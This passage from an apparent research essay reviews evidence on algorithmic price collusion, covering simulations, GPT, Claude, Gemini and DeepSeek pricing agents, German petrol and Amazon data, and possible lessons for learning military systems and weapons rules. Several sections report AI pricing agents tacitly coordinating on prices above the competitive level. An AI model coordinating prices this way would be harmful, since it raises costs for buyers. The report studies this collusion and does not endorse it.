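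Unequal costs disrupted collusion more. When one seller's unit cost was 1 and the other's was 0.8, collusion no longer lasted. The low-cost seller did best with a program from the group that colluded little, usually one that learned slowly, and used its cost advantage to undercut its rival. Calvano and colleagues found a profit gain of 76 percent with a much larger difference, unit costs of 1 and 0.5, but their programs trained together with identical settings, whereas Luo and colleagues let each firm choose the program that served it best.

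### Different algorithms and different speeds

Opposing sides may also use different learning methods. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* tested bandit algorithms under three kinds of demand and found that high prices lasted only when copies of the same algorithm, such as UCB, competed. Whenever different algorithms competed, prices quickly reached the competitive level.

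The likely reason is that UCB makes no random choices, so two copies that receive similar profits try the same prices at about the same time. Each copy then learns what a high price earns when its rival also charges a high price, but seldom learns what undercutting would earn. A rival using a different algorithm breaks this pattern by trying other prices in the same round. Sellers that have never met can therefore coordinate if they happen to use the same software.

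Luo and colleagues compared Q-learning with a version of UCB that remembers the last round's prices. The UCB programs colluded more with each other than Q-learners did. But when a firm could also choose a Q-learner that started from a random table, that Q-learner was a best reply to most of the UCB programs, although trained Q-learners easily exploited it. They leave a full comparison of mixed algorithms to later work.

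Programs that use the same method may still learn at different speeds. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) derives how fast firms would want their programs to learn. Each program charges the high price with some probability and keeps lowering that probability. The probability falls faster if the program has a higher learning rate or would gain more at that moment by charging the low price. The programs always end at the low price, so the firms care only about the profits they make on the way down.

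The best learning speed depends on how much a seller gains by undercutting a rival that charges high, and how much it gains by charging low against a rival that already does. In one example, each seller earns 8 if both charge high and loses 1 if both charge low. If only one charges low, it earns 9 and the other loses 3. The first gain is then 1 and the second is 2, so a program that learns fast and soon charges low gives the rival's program more reason to cut its own price.

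Both firms therefore slow their programs' learning. If each program starts out charging the high price 90 percent of the time, neither firm gains by changing its learning rate when both rates are about 0.48. At those rates, the high price disappears after about 2.5 units of time, compared with 1.2 if both rates were 1.

When the first gain is at least as large as the second, each firm always does better with a faster program. The earlier two-price game, with payoffs of 10, 14, 2 and 6, meets this condition because charging the low price gains 4 whatever the rival does. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues say that games in which one side's gain is the other's loss also reward speed and lead to an "algorithmic arms race", but they leave the proof to later work.

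### Language models as strangers

A language model enters a market with extensive training but no knowledge of the particular rival it will meet. In a 2024 study, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices in the standard two-seller market for 300 rounds. Each agent had an instruction to maximize long-run profit, a record of recent rounds and its own short notes, according to *Who Leads and Who Collects*. The agents soon reached prices above the competitive level, and their notes mentioned the danger of price wars. Small changes in the instructions' wording changed how much they colluded.

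Luo and colleagues could not repeat that experiment because the original models were no longer available, so they used newer ones. Without any history of play or advice on strategy, GPT-5 mini charged the competitive price unless the game started at high prices. GPT-5 nano mostly went straight to the competitive price, whoever its partner was.

The results changed when the prompt included a record of earlier games. One version of GPT-5 mini had a record of play against a tit-for-tat partner and advice to predict its new partner's strategy and respond to it. Another had a record of play against a Q-learner that was hard to exploit. Both versions earned close to the full monopoly profit when paired with copies of themselves and with each other. The version with the tit-for-tat record could also rebuild cooperation with some partners after a long period of competition by repeatedly offering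 the high price.

Luo and colleagues' experiment is the strongest evidence here that cooperation can carry over to a partner the model has not met before. The model had learned from partners that cooperated but also retaliated. The prisoner's dilemma experiment in which agents learned to cooperate by training with a mixed pool of partners supports the same conclusion. But Luo and colleagues ran only 50 rounds with four prices, and used the same language model on both sides.

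*Who Leads and Who Collects* put different models in the same market. Four sellers competed for 200 rounds, using the cheapest models from four companies: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The study ran each combination 20 times and measured collusion by profit.

| Sellers | Profit index | Average price | Runs that settled |
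|---|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

GPT's profit was low because its prices drifted far above the monopoly level, not because it competed. Prices also rarely settled in markets with two GPT sellers, whichever model the other two sellers used.

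Mixing models did not reduce collusion in general. The average collusion index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be chance. Gemini started at high prices and stopped lowering them after about 30 rounds, so markets with two Gemini sellers tended to end with high prices. The market with one of each model was clearly less collusive than the average single-model market, and half of its runs ended near the competitive price. With only 20 runs of each combination, the other differences between mixed and single-model markets are uncertain.

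In two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. The DeepSeek sellers charged about six cents less than the Gemini sellers in their shared market and took more customers. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini cut its price in response to a new undercut only 22 percent of the time. A model that keeps prices high without retaliating is easy to exploit, as the Y programs were in the two-price example.

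### Whether shared training data is enough

Most language models learn from overlapping collections of public text, so two models that have never interacted might still predict a rival's behavior in similar ways. Schelling's subjects used this kind of shared knowledge to coordinate on Grand Central Station without consulting each other.

Copies of the same model seem to coordinate this way. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, every Gemini seller opened at exactly 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, in 220 cases each. But the instructions may explain these prices better than the training text does. They set the unit cost at 1 and allowed prices from 0 to 5, so 2.50 is the middle of that range and 3.00 is halfway between the cost and the highest price. Rivals who wrote their own instructions might not share such a starting point.

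Different models opened at different prices, which is some evidence that overlapping training data does not give them a common convention. Gemini and Claude still ended at almost the same price when they shared a market, so they probably found it by watching each other. *Who Leads and Who Collects* also describes a 2026 study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which pairs of sellers chose how much to produce. Pairs using models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs using the same model.

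The same model can also behave very differently in different experiments. GPT-5 nano priced competitively in the study by Luo and colleagues, which had two sellers and capped prices at the monopoly level. It drifted above the monopoly price in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, which had four sellers and allowed prices up to 5. Neither study varied the training data, so we can't separate its effect from that of the model's design or instructions. Researchers could isolate that effect by training otherwise identical models on overlapping and separate collections of text, then having them play each other.

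### First contact between military systems

None of these experiments involved weapons, so any implications for military systems are inferred. Suppose each military trains its system against copies of itself, sees it learn restraint, and stops its learning before fielding it. The rematching tests suggest that much of this restraint would disappear when the two systems met, even if both had ended training in the same calm pattern. Each system would do what it had learned to do in unfamiliar situations. With the payoffs in the military version of the two-price game, that would probably be provocation, but it could be peaceful if attacking never brought an advantage in a single encounter. An elaborate feud learned in training would also be unlikely to continue against a new opponent.

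A cautious rule on one side may not help. If one military programmed its system to hold back until attacked and then retaliate forever, the 77 percent figure suggests that a learned opponent could easily provoke it within a few encounters. If the system always held back instead, an opponent like the X programs would keep attacking after one accidental clash because the other side never responded.

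If both systems kept learning, restraint could develop again, but 40,000 encounters could take years on a border and only days between a radar and a jammer. Luo and colleagues' result with unequal costs suggests that a stronger force might prefer a system that presses its advantage. With the payoffs in the two-price game, both sides would want faster learners, and faster learning would shorten any period of calm. A side would prefer slower learning only if it lost much more by being attacked while holding back than it gained by attacking a restrained enemy.

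Two militaries that used the same language model might make the same opening move, and a model that had been exposed to examples of cooperation backed by retaliation might be able to restore calm after a clash. However, each side would write its own instructions and keep them secret, and the pricing agents were sensitive to small changes in wording. The mixed markets also suggest that one erratic system could keep the other from settling into any stable pattern, including a peaceful one.

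## Pricing software in real markets

The pricing results so far come from simulations and proofs. Economists can also check whether prices rise when real firms adopt pricing software, which sellers of petrol, medicine and many other goods already use. In some markets prices do rise. The reason is harder to establish, because outsiders can see a firm's prices but rarely the program that sets them.

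### Finding the stations that switched

German petrol stations must report every price change to a government unit within a minute, and websites and phone apps pass the prices on to drivers. The reports give economists a detailed record of prices at about 16,000 stations and let a station's software track its rivals' prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) uses this record to study what happened to stations' margins (the pump price, net of tax, minus the wholesale price) after pricing software became widely available in 2017.

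Nobody publishes a list of the gasoline stations that use pricing software. *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2022) gives this as a key reason for the lack of field evidence, and infers adoption from how a station sets its prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), by two members of the team, describes the method. The team tracked how often each station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each of these four markers, they looked for the week when the station's behaviour changed most sharply.

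Because one sharp change could have many causes, such as a new manager, the team counted a station as an adopter only if at least two markers changed within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations qualified. Most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when software companies were promoting these products in Germany.

Adopters might have earned more anyway, for example because better-run stations are quicker to buy new software. To allow for this, the team predicted whether a station would adopt from the share of its brand's other stations that had. A brand that subsidizes the software makes adoption cheaper for all its stations, whatever the conditions at any one of them. Using this method, the team estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15 percent. The estimate could still be misleading if brands that bought the software also changed their pricing policy in other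 ways.

### One adopter or two

Higher margins alone do not show that competition weakened, because the software might predict demand better. If so, stations without nearby rivals should also earn higher margins. Assad and colleagues found that margins rose only at stations that had competitors. In areas with two or three stations, they rose only if every station had adopted the software. Clark and Ershov estimated that increase at almost 40 percent, compared with areas where no station had adopted it.

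*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study with slightly different markers, gives more detail on areas with two stations. Of nearly 1,300 such areas, 780 had no station that ever adopted the software, 390 had one, and about 100 had two, so the main result depends on a small part of the data. The average margin without adoption was 8.4 cents a litre, and it rose by 3.2 cents when both stations adopted. With a standard error of 1.2 cents, the data are compatible with an increase of about 10 to 66 percent.

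The increase came slowly:

| Time since adoption | Change in margin, one adopter (cents per litre) | Change in margin, two adopters (cents per litre) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | 0.0 | +0.6 |
| 7 to 12 months | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| More than 12 months | −0.1 | +3.9 |

Only the last figure for two adopters differs from zero at the usual 5 percent significance level. Assad and colleagues see the delay as a sign that the programs were learning to collude, because the programs that Calvano and colleagues simulated also took a long time to learn this. If each round in those simulations lasted a few minutes, profits would take at least a year to rise substantially.

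However, the delay is weak evidence of learning. Assad and colleagues note that human cartels can be just as slow, and that the vitamin cartels of the 1990s took several years to raise prices. The data also end in December 2018, so the last row covers only areas where both stations had adopted by the end of 2017, and these early pairs may differ from later ones.

When both stations had adopted pricing software, the chance that one answered the other's price cut with its own cut within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points. Responses to price increases did not become more common. In areas without adopters, the station that usually charged more was the cheaper one on about 10 percent of days. After both stations adopted, this share fell by an estimated 13 points. A share of 10 percent can't fall that far, so the estimate is rough, but it is consistent with this kind of undercutting having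 stopped. Assad and colleagues conclude that the programs learned from each other that undercutting is unprofitable.

This looks like the punishment in the simulations, but part of the result follows from how the team identified adopters. A station could qualify as an adopter because it had started responding faster to its rivals, so adopters' fast responses are unsurprising. The identification method does not explain why they sped up only for price cuts, or why margins rose.

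### What the software does

Assad and colleagues also looked for information on the programs. Software companies advertise "machine learning" and "neural networks" and promise to help stations avoid price wars, but reveal little else. One Danish company, a2i Systems, has published an outline of its method. The program collects the station's own prices and sales, rivals' prices, and data on traffic and other conditions. A neural network then predicts what each price would achieve, and the program sets the price that best serves the station's goal. The designers adapted the method from work on encouraging children to be more active in playgrounds.

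The outline does not mention experimenting with prices, which Q-learning requires. Assad and colleagues cite a 1990 result by the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts that firms cannot reach a collusive equilibrium if they learn only from their rivals' past behaviour and choose the best price for the current round. The petrol programs may do more than this, since the outline suggests that they plan prices over a whole day. It is also unclear whether this software was used in Germany. A trade magazine wrote in 2017 that German stations could buy it, but the company told the researchers that it had never been active there.

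Two stations might also have bought the same program. A supplier that sets prices for both and sees data from both could coordinate high prices, even if neither station's program ever learned anything about the other's. Competition lawyers call this hub-and-spoke collusion. Clark and Ershov note that researchers cannot observe which program each station uses, and they recommend that competition authorities carry out a census. They also describe more than 20 American lawsuits filed in 2022 and 2023 against RealPage, which sells rent-setting software. The plaintiffs claim that landlords used it to coordinate on higher rents.

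### Simple rules on Amazon

More is known about the programs that independent sellers use on Amazon. Amazon lists all offers for the same product on one page and usually gives the most prominent place to the cheapest, so a seller gains a lot by slightly undercutting everyone else. Many sellers pay a company to adjust their prices automatically.

Musolff models two common pricing rules in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars and Tacit Collusion*. An undercutter prices just below its cheapest rival until it reaches a floor. A cycler does the same, but when it reaches its floor it jumps back to a high price, which sellers call resetting. The seller picks the floor and the ceiling, and the program does not learn.

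The two rules had opposite effects. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* reports that firms that started using repricing tools cut their prices by about 17 percent, and market prices fell by almost 10 percent. When a seller in a market with fewer than six serious competitors adopted resetting, competitors raised their prices too, and market prices eventually rose by 11.4 percent. In the same market, the two changes would roughly cancel out.

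Two undercutters push each other's prices down to their floors. An undercutter facing a cycler follows its price up as well as down, so the cycler can choose the range in which prices move. In Musolff's model, it chooses a range in which the average price is the monopoly price. Prices could be much higher if more sellers adopted resetting, but such cycles are still rare, even among products with at least one seller that uses a repricing tool.

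Klein's Q-learners produced similar cycles, so an observer who saw only the prices would struggle to distinguish a program that learned this pattern over many thousands of rounds from one that follows a short rule its owner wrote.

High prices are also an unreliable sign of collusion on Amazon, because sellers compete for advertising as well as on price. If their programs learn not to outbid each other for advertising, costs fall and prices may fall too. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) examines this in simulations and Amazon data. It finds that wider use of algorithms goes with lower prices where shoppers find searching harder, relative to markets where searching is easy. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher*, prices rise above the competitive level when shoppers compare more products.

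### A fast seller that always undercuts

Speed alone can also raise prices. Brown and MacKay studied online sellers of medicines, some of which could change their prices faster than others. *Who Leads and Who Collects* summarizes their 2023 paper as finding that prices rise for all sellers when only some have the faster technology. In their account, one seller that reliably reacts to the other is enough to raise prices, whereas the high prices in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* come from a pair of matching rules.

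The following market shows how this works. Suppose that producing the good costs nothing, and that each seller sells

12 − 2 × (own price) + (rival's price)

If both sellers choose their prices at the same time, the competitive price is 4, and each earns 32 a round. At the monopoly price of 6, each would earn 36.

Now suppose that the fast seller's software always charges 0.5 less than the slow seller, and that the slow seller knows this. If the slow seller charges *p*, it sells

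12 − 2*p* + (*p* − 0.5) = 11.5 − *p*

The slow seller's profit at price *p* is *p* × (11.5 − *p*), which is highest at 5.75. The fast seller then charges 5.25. The slow seller earns about 33.1 and the fast one about 38.1, both more than they would earn under competition. The average price is 5.50, which gives a collusion index of 0.75.

The slow seller charges more because cutting its price gains it fewer sales. Lowering its price by 1 would normally gain it two sales, but against the fast seller's rule it gains only one, because the fast seller's price falls as well.

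The slow seller is making its best choice given the fast seller's rule, and neither seller has misjudged the market. The fast seller benefits because its software commits it to undercutting by a small, predictable amount. It could earn about 39.4 in a single round by cutting its price further, to about 4.44, but software that did so would give the slow seller a reason to lower its own price. No program in this example has learned to punish. The rule follows every price increase as well as every cut and does not maintain any particular price, although its response to cuts could be called a standing threat.

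Firms could make such commitments before they had learning software. In 2015 Shell promised German holders of its loyalty card that its stations would match the lowest price among the ten nearest stations within 30 minutes. Studies that Assad and colleagues cite found that average petrol prices rose quickly after the promise. Assad and colleagues also repeated their own analysis without the Shell stations, and the results held.

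Assad and colleagues tested Brown and MacKay's explanation by looking at stations whose only rival had adopted the software. If speed alone raised prices, these stations should have earned higher margins, but their margins did not change significantly. The test may be weak, because the average response time fell only from 64 to 54 minutes among stations where it changed sharply, and that may not be much of an advantage. Assad and colleagues think Brown and MacKay's model fits other markets better, such as cold medicine.

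MacKay and Weinstein (2022) argue that one firm with a superior algorithm can raise prices across a market without colluding, so antitrust law cannot solve the problem. This may have larger legal implications than learned collusion.

### High prices without threats

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) prove that prices can stay high even if neither seller makes threats and both maximize profit.

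In one model, a seller first deploys a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run earns at least as much as the best single fixed price would have earned against the prices its rival actually charged. A second seller then enters and looks for a profitable way to price against this algorithm. It can do well even if it ignores the first seller's prices and draws its own at random from a fixed probability distribution. Because the second seller never reacts to the first seller's prices, it cannot threaten to retaliate against price cuts.

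Suppose again that the good costs nothing to produce. Buyers will pay up to 1 and buy from the cheaper seller. The second seller draws its price so that the chance of its being at least *p* is 0.37/*p*, for every *p* between 0.37 and 1. If the first seller charges *p* and wins any ties, it earns on average

*p* × 0.37/*p* = 0.37

whatever price it picks. A lower price wins more customers, but the gain exactly offsets the loss on each sale. The first seller therefore has no reason to undercut, and a slight adjustment to the schedule would make the top price of 1 its best choice.

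At that price the first seller makes the sale in 37 percent of rounds. The second seller makes it in the rest, at an average price of about 0.58, so each earns about 0.37 a round. Buyers pay 0.74 on average, whereas ordinary competition would push the price close to zero. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues get the same figure, 2/e, in their numerical work, although the guarantees they prove are smaller.

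They also show that an equilibrium of this kind exists, in which neither seller would gain by switching algorithms. But if both sellers use common no-regret algorithms in this simple market, prices fall to the competitive level. High prices therefore depend on the sellers behaving differently, which weakens the reassuring finding that a mixture of algorithms tends to restore competition. The result is theoretical, and the petrol and Amazon studies do not test whether real sellers behave this way.

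### What the field evidence can separate

The German data are strong evidence against better forecasting as the main explanation for higher petrol margins, because stations without rivals gained little. They are weaker evidence against a one-sided speed advantage, and they cannot distinguish between learned retaliation, a programmed price-matching rule, a common supplier, and failed learning.

The slow rise in margins that Assad and colleagues found is compatible with both learned collusion and failed learning. They argue that it counts against failed learning, because programs that had simply not learned to compete would have had high margins from the start, which might then have fallen. But in Banchio and Mantegazza's spontaneous coupling, which is also a failure of learning, prices can start low and rise later.

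The Amazon study identifies cause better than the petrol study because Musolff had data from a supplier of repricing tools showing which rule each seller had chosen. Researchers would need similar access to the petrol stations' programs to separate the remaining explanations for the petrol results. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test programs in simulated markets before firms use them, for instance by checking whether a program responds to a rival's price cut in a way that keeps prices high.

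### Reading an adversary's systems

An analyst who watches another state's drones or jammers faces the same problem with less information. The petrol researchers had a complete and accurate record of prices at thousands of stations, and they knew roughly when the software arrived. An adversary publishes no such record and may fake what its systems do. The analyst may also have only one border to study, and no similar border where neither side has fielded a learning system to compare it with.

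Even detecting such a system could be hard. Faster reactions might come from new software, better-trained crews or new orders. The petrol team faced a similar problem, so it required two markers to change together, but it still could not confirm that any particular station had bought a program.

An analyst who knows that a machine is in control still has to predict what it will do. Suppose a drone answers every approach within seconds. It may have learned that approaches stop when it responds, or its designers may have written a fixed rule. A fixed rule will produce the same response until someone rewrites it, but a learned response might disappear when the analyst's side introduces a different type of drone. Coordination between the collusive pricing programs mostly disappeared in the same way when their partner changed.

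Intent is even harder to infer. A program that always undercuts its rival looks like a fierce competitor, but in the example above it raised prices for everyone. If military payoffs had a similar structure, a fast system that always stayed slightly more aggressive than its opponent would give that opponent a reason to become less aggressive, even if the system's designers wanted only an advantage. Observers could also mistake a quiet border for a sign that the states have chosen restraint.

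The petrol study suggests a way to narrow the possibilities by looking for cases where the explanations predict different behaviour. Its most informative comparison was with stations that had no rivals. An analyst could likewise check whether a system behaves the same way where nobody opposes it, because a patrol that makes the same aggressive turns over an empty sea is probably not reacting to anyone. The analyst could also check whether the system eases off when its opponent does, as the rule in the worked example would, though a rule that only retaliates might not. Economists can test such responses by forcing a price cut in a simulation, but a deliberate provocation at a border could start the conflict the analyst wants to avoid.

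## Whether opposing military systems learn against each other

The standard pricing results come from programs that affect each other's learning. Opposing military systems may not affect each other's learning, even if both learned their behaviour from experience. Applying the pricing results requires knowing when each system learns and from which opponent.

### Three ways of learning about an enemy

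A system could learn while it faces the enemy. It could also behave the same way throughout each encounter and change only when engineers retrain it on recordings of past ones. Or engineers could train it against a simulated enemy, then switch learning off before deploying it.

| Arrangement | What the system learns from | Closest pricing setup |
|---|---|---|
| Learning during contact | The enemy's responses as they happen | Two Q-learners that learn while they compete |
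| Updating between encounters | Recordings of the enemy's earlier behaviour | Calculating the best plan against a partner with a frozen policy |
| Training against a model, then freezing | A simulated enemy that one side built | Rematching programs from different training runs |

Opposing military systems reproduce the standard pricing experiment only if they learn while in contact with each other. Pricing programs lost most of their coordination when they were rematched with partners they had not trained against. Coordination would probably be harder still for military systems that each trained against a model of the other. The rematched programs had at least trained in the same market with the same learning method, whereas two militaries would use different simulators, payoffs and methods.

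Engineers who update their software between encounters have an advantage over a Q-learner. If the enemy's software stays the same between updates, they can study it as a fixed environment and look for the best response to it, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did when they audited trained pricing programs. Restraint that has never been tested might not last once engineers do this.

The military version of the two-price example shows that the engineers would need to know how likely A is to answer a provocation. Suppose A's software sometimes answers by provoking for two rounds before it holds back again. If B provokes once and A answers, B gets payoffs of 14, 6 and 6 over three rounds instead of 10, 10 and 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, B gains 4 in the first round and then loses 4 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.81 = 6.84. If A answers with probability *p*, provoking raises B's expected total when 6.84*p*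 is less than 4, or when *p* is below about 0.58.

B's engineers can estimate *p*, the chance that A answers a provocation, only from past provocations. If the recordings contain 20 accidental ones and A answered 12, the estimate is 60 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 80 percent. If they contain none, the engineers learn nothing about how A would respond. Calm periods therefore produce the least information about whether an attack would benefit B, and engineers who update from recordings alone may leave a peaceful pattern in place because they lack evidence against it.

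### Radars and jammers

Electronic warfare, the contest over radio and radar signals, is the most likely place for two military systems to learn during contact. A radar sends pulses and detects their echoes. A jammer hides the echoes with noise or sends false ones. Traditional jammers match the signal they receive to a library of known radars and use the response engineers prepared for that radar. When a radar changes its signal, the jammer may fail until engineers update the library, so each side adapts to the other between encounters.

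In the early 2010s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started programmes called Adaptive Radar Countermeasures and Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare. Both aimed to build equipment that could work out in the field how to respond to an unfamiliar signal. If a radar adapted equally quickly, the equipment and the radar would be learning against each other, as pricing programs do. But militaries keep secret how their jammers in service work, and a research programme's aims are weak evidence of what their aircraft carry.

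The two sides in such a contest may have nothing to gain by colluding. Suppose a radar chooses one of two frequencies and a jammer chooses one to block. If the choices match, the jammer gains 1 and the radar loses 1. Otherwise, the radar gains 1 and the jammer loses 1. The payoffs always add up to zero, so no pattern of play can be better for both, even if the game is repeated. Either side can secure an average of zero by choosing at random, so although the folk theorem allows many average payoffs in other repeated games, the only one possible in equilibrium here is zero for each side.

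Restraint becomes possible if transmitting also harms the sender. A transmission can reveal a system's position and let the enemy record its methods. Suppose that a side that transmits gains 1 at the other's expense but loses 0.3 by exposing itself. The two sides then face a prisoner's dilemma. If both stay silent, both earn 0. If both transmit, both earn 1 − 1 − 0.3 = −0.3. If only one transmits, it earns 0.7 and the other loses 1.

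Militaries already show restraint of this kind. They keep some radar and jamming settings, called wartime reserve modes, unused in peacetime so that rivals cannot prepare for them. But commanders impose that limit. A learning jammer would learn to hold back only if its designers included a penalty for revealing its techniques in its payoff. If the payoff measured only how well it blinded the radar, the jammer would learn to use its best technique at once.

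### Air combat

Research on air combat relies more on simulation. In DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials in 2020, teams entered programs that flew simulated F-16 fighters in close combat, and the winning program beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five of their fights. *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (Black, 2024), a Naval Postgraduate School dissertation, describes PHANG-MAN, which came second. It switches between several manoeuvre policies during a fight. Its designers trained these policies separately from the part that chooses among them.

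DARPA later moved learned agents into a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board. In 2023 it flew against a human-piloted F-16. DARPA reported that the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The X-62A resembles a system that engineers update between encounters, except that its opponent was a friendly pilot, not another learning program.

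Restraint has little value in a simulated dogfight. If designers reward an agent for damaging the other aircraft and penalize it for taking damage, it gains nothing by breaking off the fight, and the fight ends before either side could reciprocate the other's restraint. Agents trained this way might still be useful for patrols, where both sides usually want to get home without shooting. Their designers would have to train them on that task, with rewards for uneventful patrols and the prospect of meeting the same opponent again.

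### Combat simulations

In *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming*, Black and Darken (2024) train agents to command whole units in Atlatl, a simple turn-based combat simulation developed by the Naval Postgraduate School. The agents form a hierarchy in which a commander sets goals for managers, who set goals for operators, who each move one unit. Black and Darken eventually want to build an adviser for military planners, and they do not expect AI to replace human judgment in the foreseeable future.

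One version of Black and Darken's agent chooses among several methods of fighting. Before each move, a neural network predicts the final score each method would reach from the current position, and the agent uses the method with the highest prediction. They found that this raised the score by 62.6 percent over their best single method. The predictions assume that the enemy will keep following one behaviour model, so the agent could choose badly if a real enemy fought differently or changed in response.

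Atlatl's scores depend on kills, losses and towns held, and users can easily change these measures. Whether the sides have any reason for restraint depends on the weights. Suppose each side would lose three units in a battle. If a kill adds 1 point and a loss subtracts 1, each side scores 3 − 3 = 0, the same as if they had avoided each other. If a loss subtracts 2 points, each scores 3 − 6 = −3, and both would do better not to fight. Points for holding towns could then give one of them a reason to attack anyway.

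The second scoring rule is closer to how strategists see war. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites Schelling's view that war is a nonzero-sum game, in which some outcomes are better for both enemies than others. Anyone with such a simulator could train two agents under each rule and compare how often they fight. This would cost little, and the result would be more directly relevant to weapons than that of another pricing experiment.

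### Weapons already in use

AI in fielded weapons mostly does jobs other than learning against an opponent. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) uses public information for 2019 to 2024 to list more than 20 systems that use AI for tasks such as finding targets, coordinating drones or advising commanders. The Russian Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target, reportedly uses AI to find targets and has been widely used in Ukraine.

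A program that recognises tanks can still adapt to an enemy, and the enemy to it, if its owner retrains it on recent images between encounters and the enemy changes its camouflage in response. The contest is close to zero-sum, so there is little reason to expect restraint. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that a model's performance can degrade after deployment, and that one trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert. A frozen system can therefore start behaving differently without having learned anything, which makes it harder for an enemy to tell whether the system is still learning.

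Human control also separates the systems. According to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the American targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 describes humans initiating actions now and AI initiating them later under human monitoring. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. If so, a human decision comes between most American systems and an enemy's response to them, and any pattern that formed would come partly from the operators.

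### Rules on weapons that change after approval

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets American policy on weapons that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It has no separate rule for weapons that learn in the field, but its rules on modification would cover them. Changes made after a system's first operational tests "will undergo appropriate V&V and T&E" (verification, validation, testing and evaluation) to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". Each new operating state, roughly a condition the system can be in, must undergo any additional tests the Pentagon's testing director requires.

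Learning during contact fits these rules badly, because a system that revised itself every second would change faster than anyone could test it. Updating between encounters fits much better, and the directive requires tests to confirm that the algorithms can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". That wording evidently refers to engineers correcting a system and returning it to service.

A retest might still miss a change in how often a system chooses each action. Suppose a patrol drone can hold its course, approach another drone or withdraw, and after an update it approaches in 60 percent of encounters instead of 10. It has no new operating states, it can move between the same states as before, and its safety features work. The drone would pass a test limited to these points, although it has become much more provocative. The directive also calls for "analysis of unanticipated emergent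 behavior" and for monitoring after fielding. Either might catch the change, but only if the testers used an opponent that responded as the real one does.

Learned restraint could count as a failure under the directive, which defines failure to include a system's inability to perform as intended. The directive also states that minimizing failures does not mean "never engaging targets". A drone that learned to leave the enemy alone when its commanders wanted it to intercept would have failed by this definition.

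Larger changes require a new review by senior officials. This applies if a modified weapon's algorithms, missions, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what they approved. The directive gives no threshold, so it is unclear whether many small updates would ever add up to a substantial difference. Because the criteria include countermeasures, a change in an adaptive adversary's behaviour could bring a modified weapon back for review even if the weapon's own algorithm had changed little.

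The exemptions cover some of the systems most likely to learn against an opponent. Autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, which could include many jammers, do not need the senior review, though other approval rules still apply. The directive does not cover autonomous cyber tools or unarmed platforms. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

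These rules may already have changed. President Trump ordered an updated directive in June 2026, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), which names the 2023 version as the one then in force. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* gives a 90-day deadline, which passed in early September. Later that month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the services not to repeat a safety review of a counter-drone weapon for the same use unless a "material change" creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Whether a retrained model needs a new review will depend on how officials interpret "material change."

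International rules are looser. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* mentions the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which sixty countries have endorsed but which is not legally binding. The declaration asks states to make sure, for example by monitoring, that critical safety features of self-learning systems have not degraded.

Governments have also discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for years, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues identify disagreement over definitions as a main obstacle. One influential proposal would count a weapon as a lethal autonomous system only if it expands its own capabilities beyond human expectations without human intervention. Few if any current weapons would qualify. A weapon that engineers retrained every month would not, no matter how much it and its opponent had adapted to each other.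 The American definition covers weapons that can select and engage targets without an operator, so it would include the retrained weapon but treat it the same as one that never changes.

A treaty that banned learning during contact would also be hard to verify. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under a Cold War missile treaty measured neutron emissions to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. No comparable measurement exists for AI systems, so a state could inspect a rival's drone and still not know whether the drone would change its behaviour in the next encounter.

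### How many encounters there are

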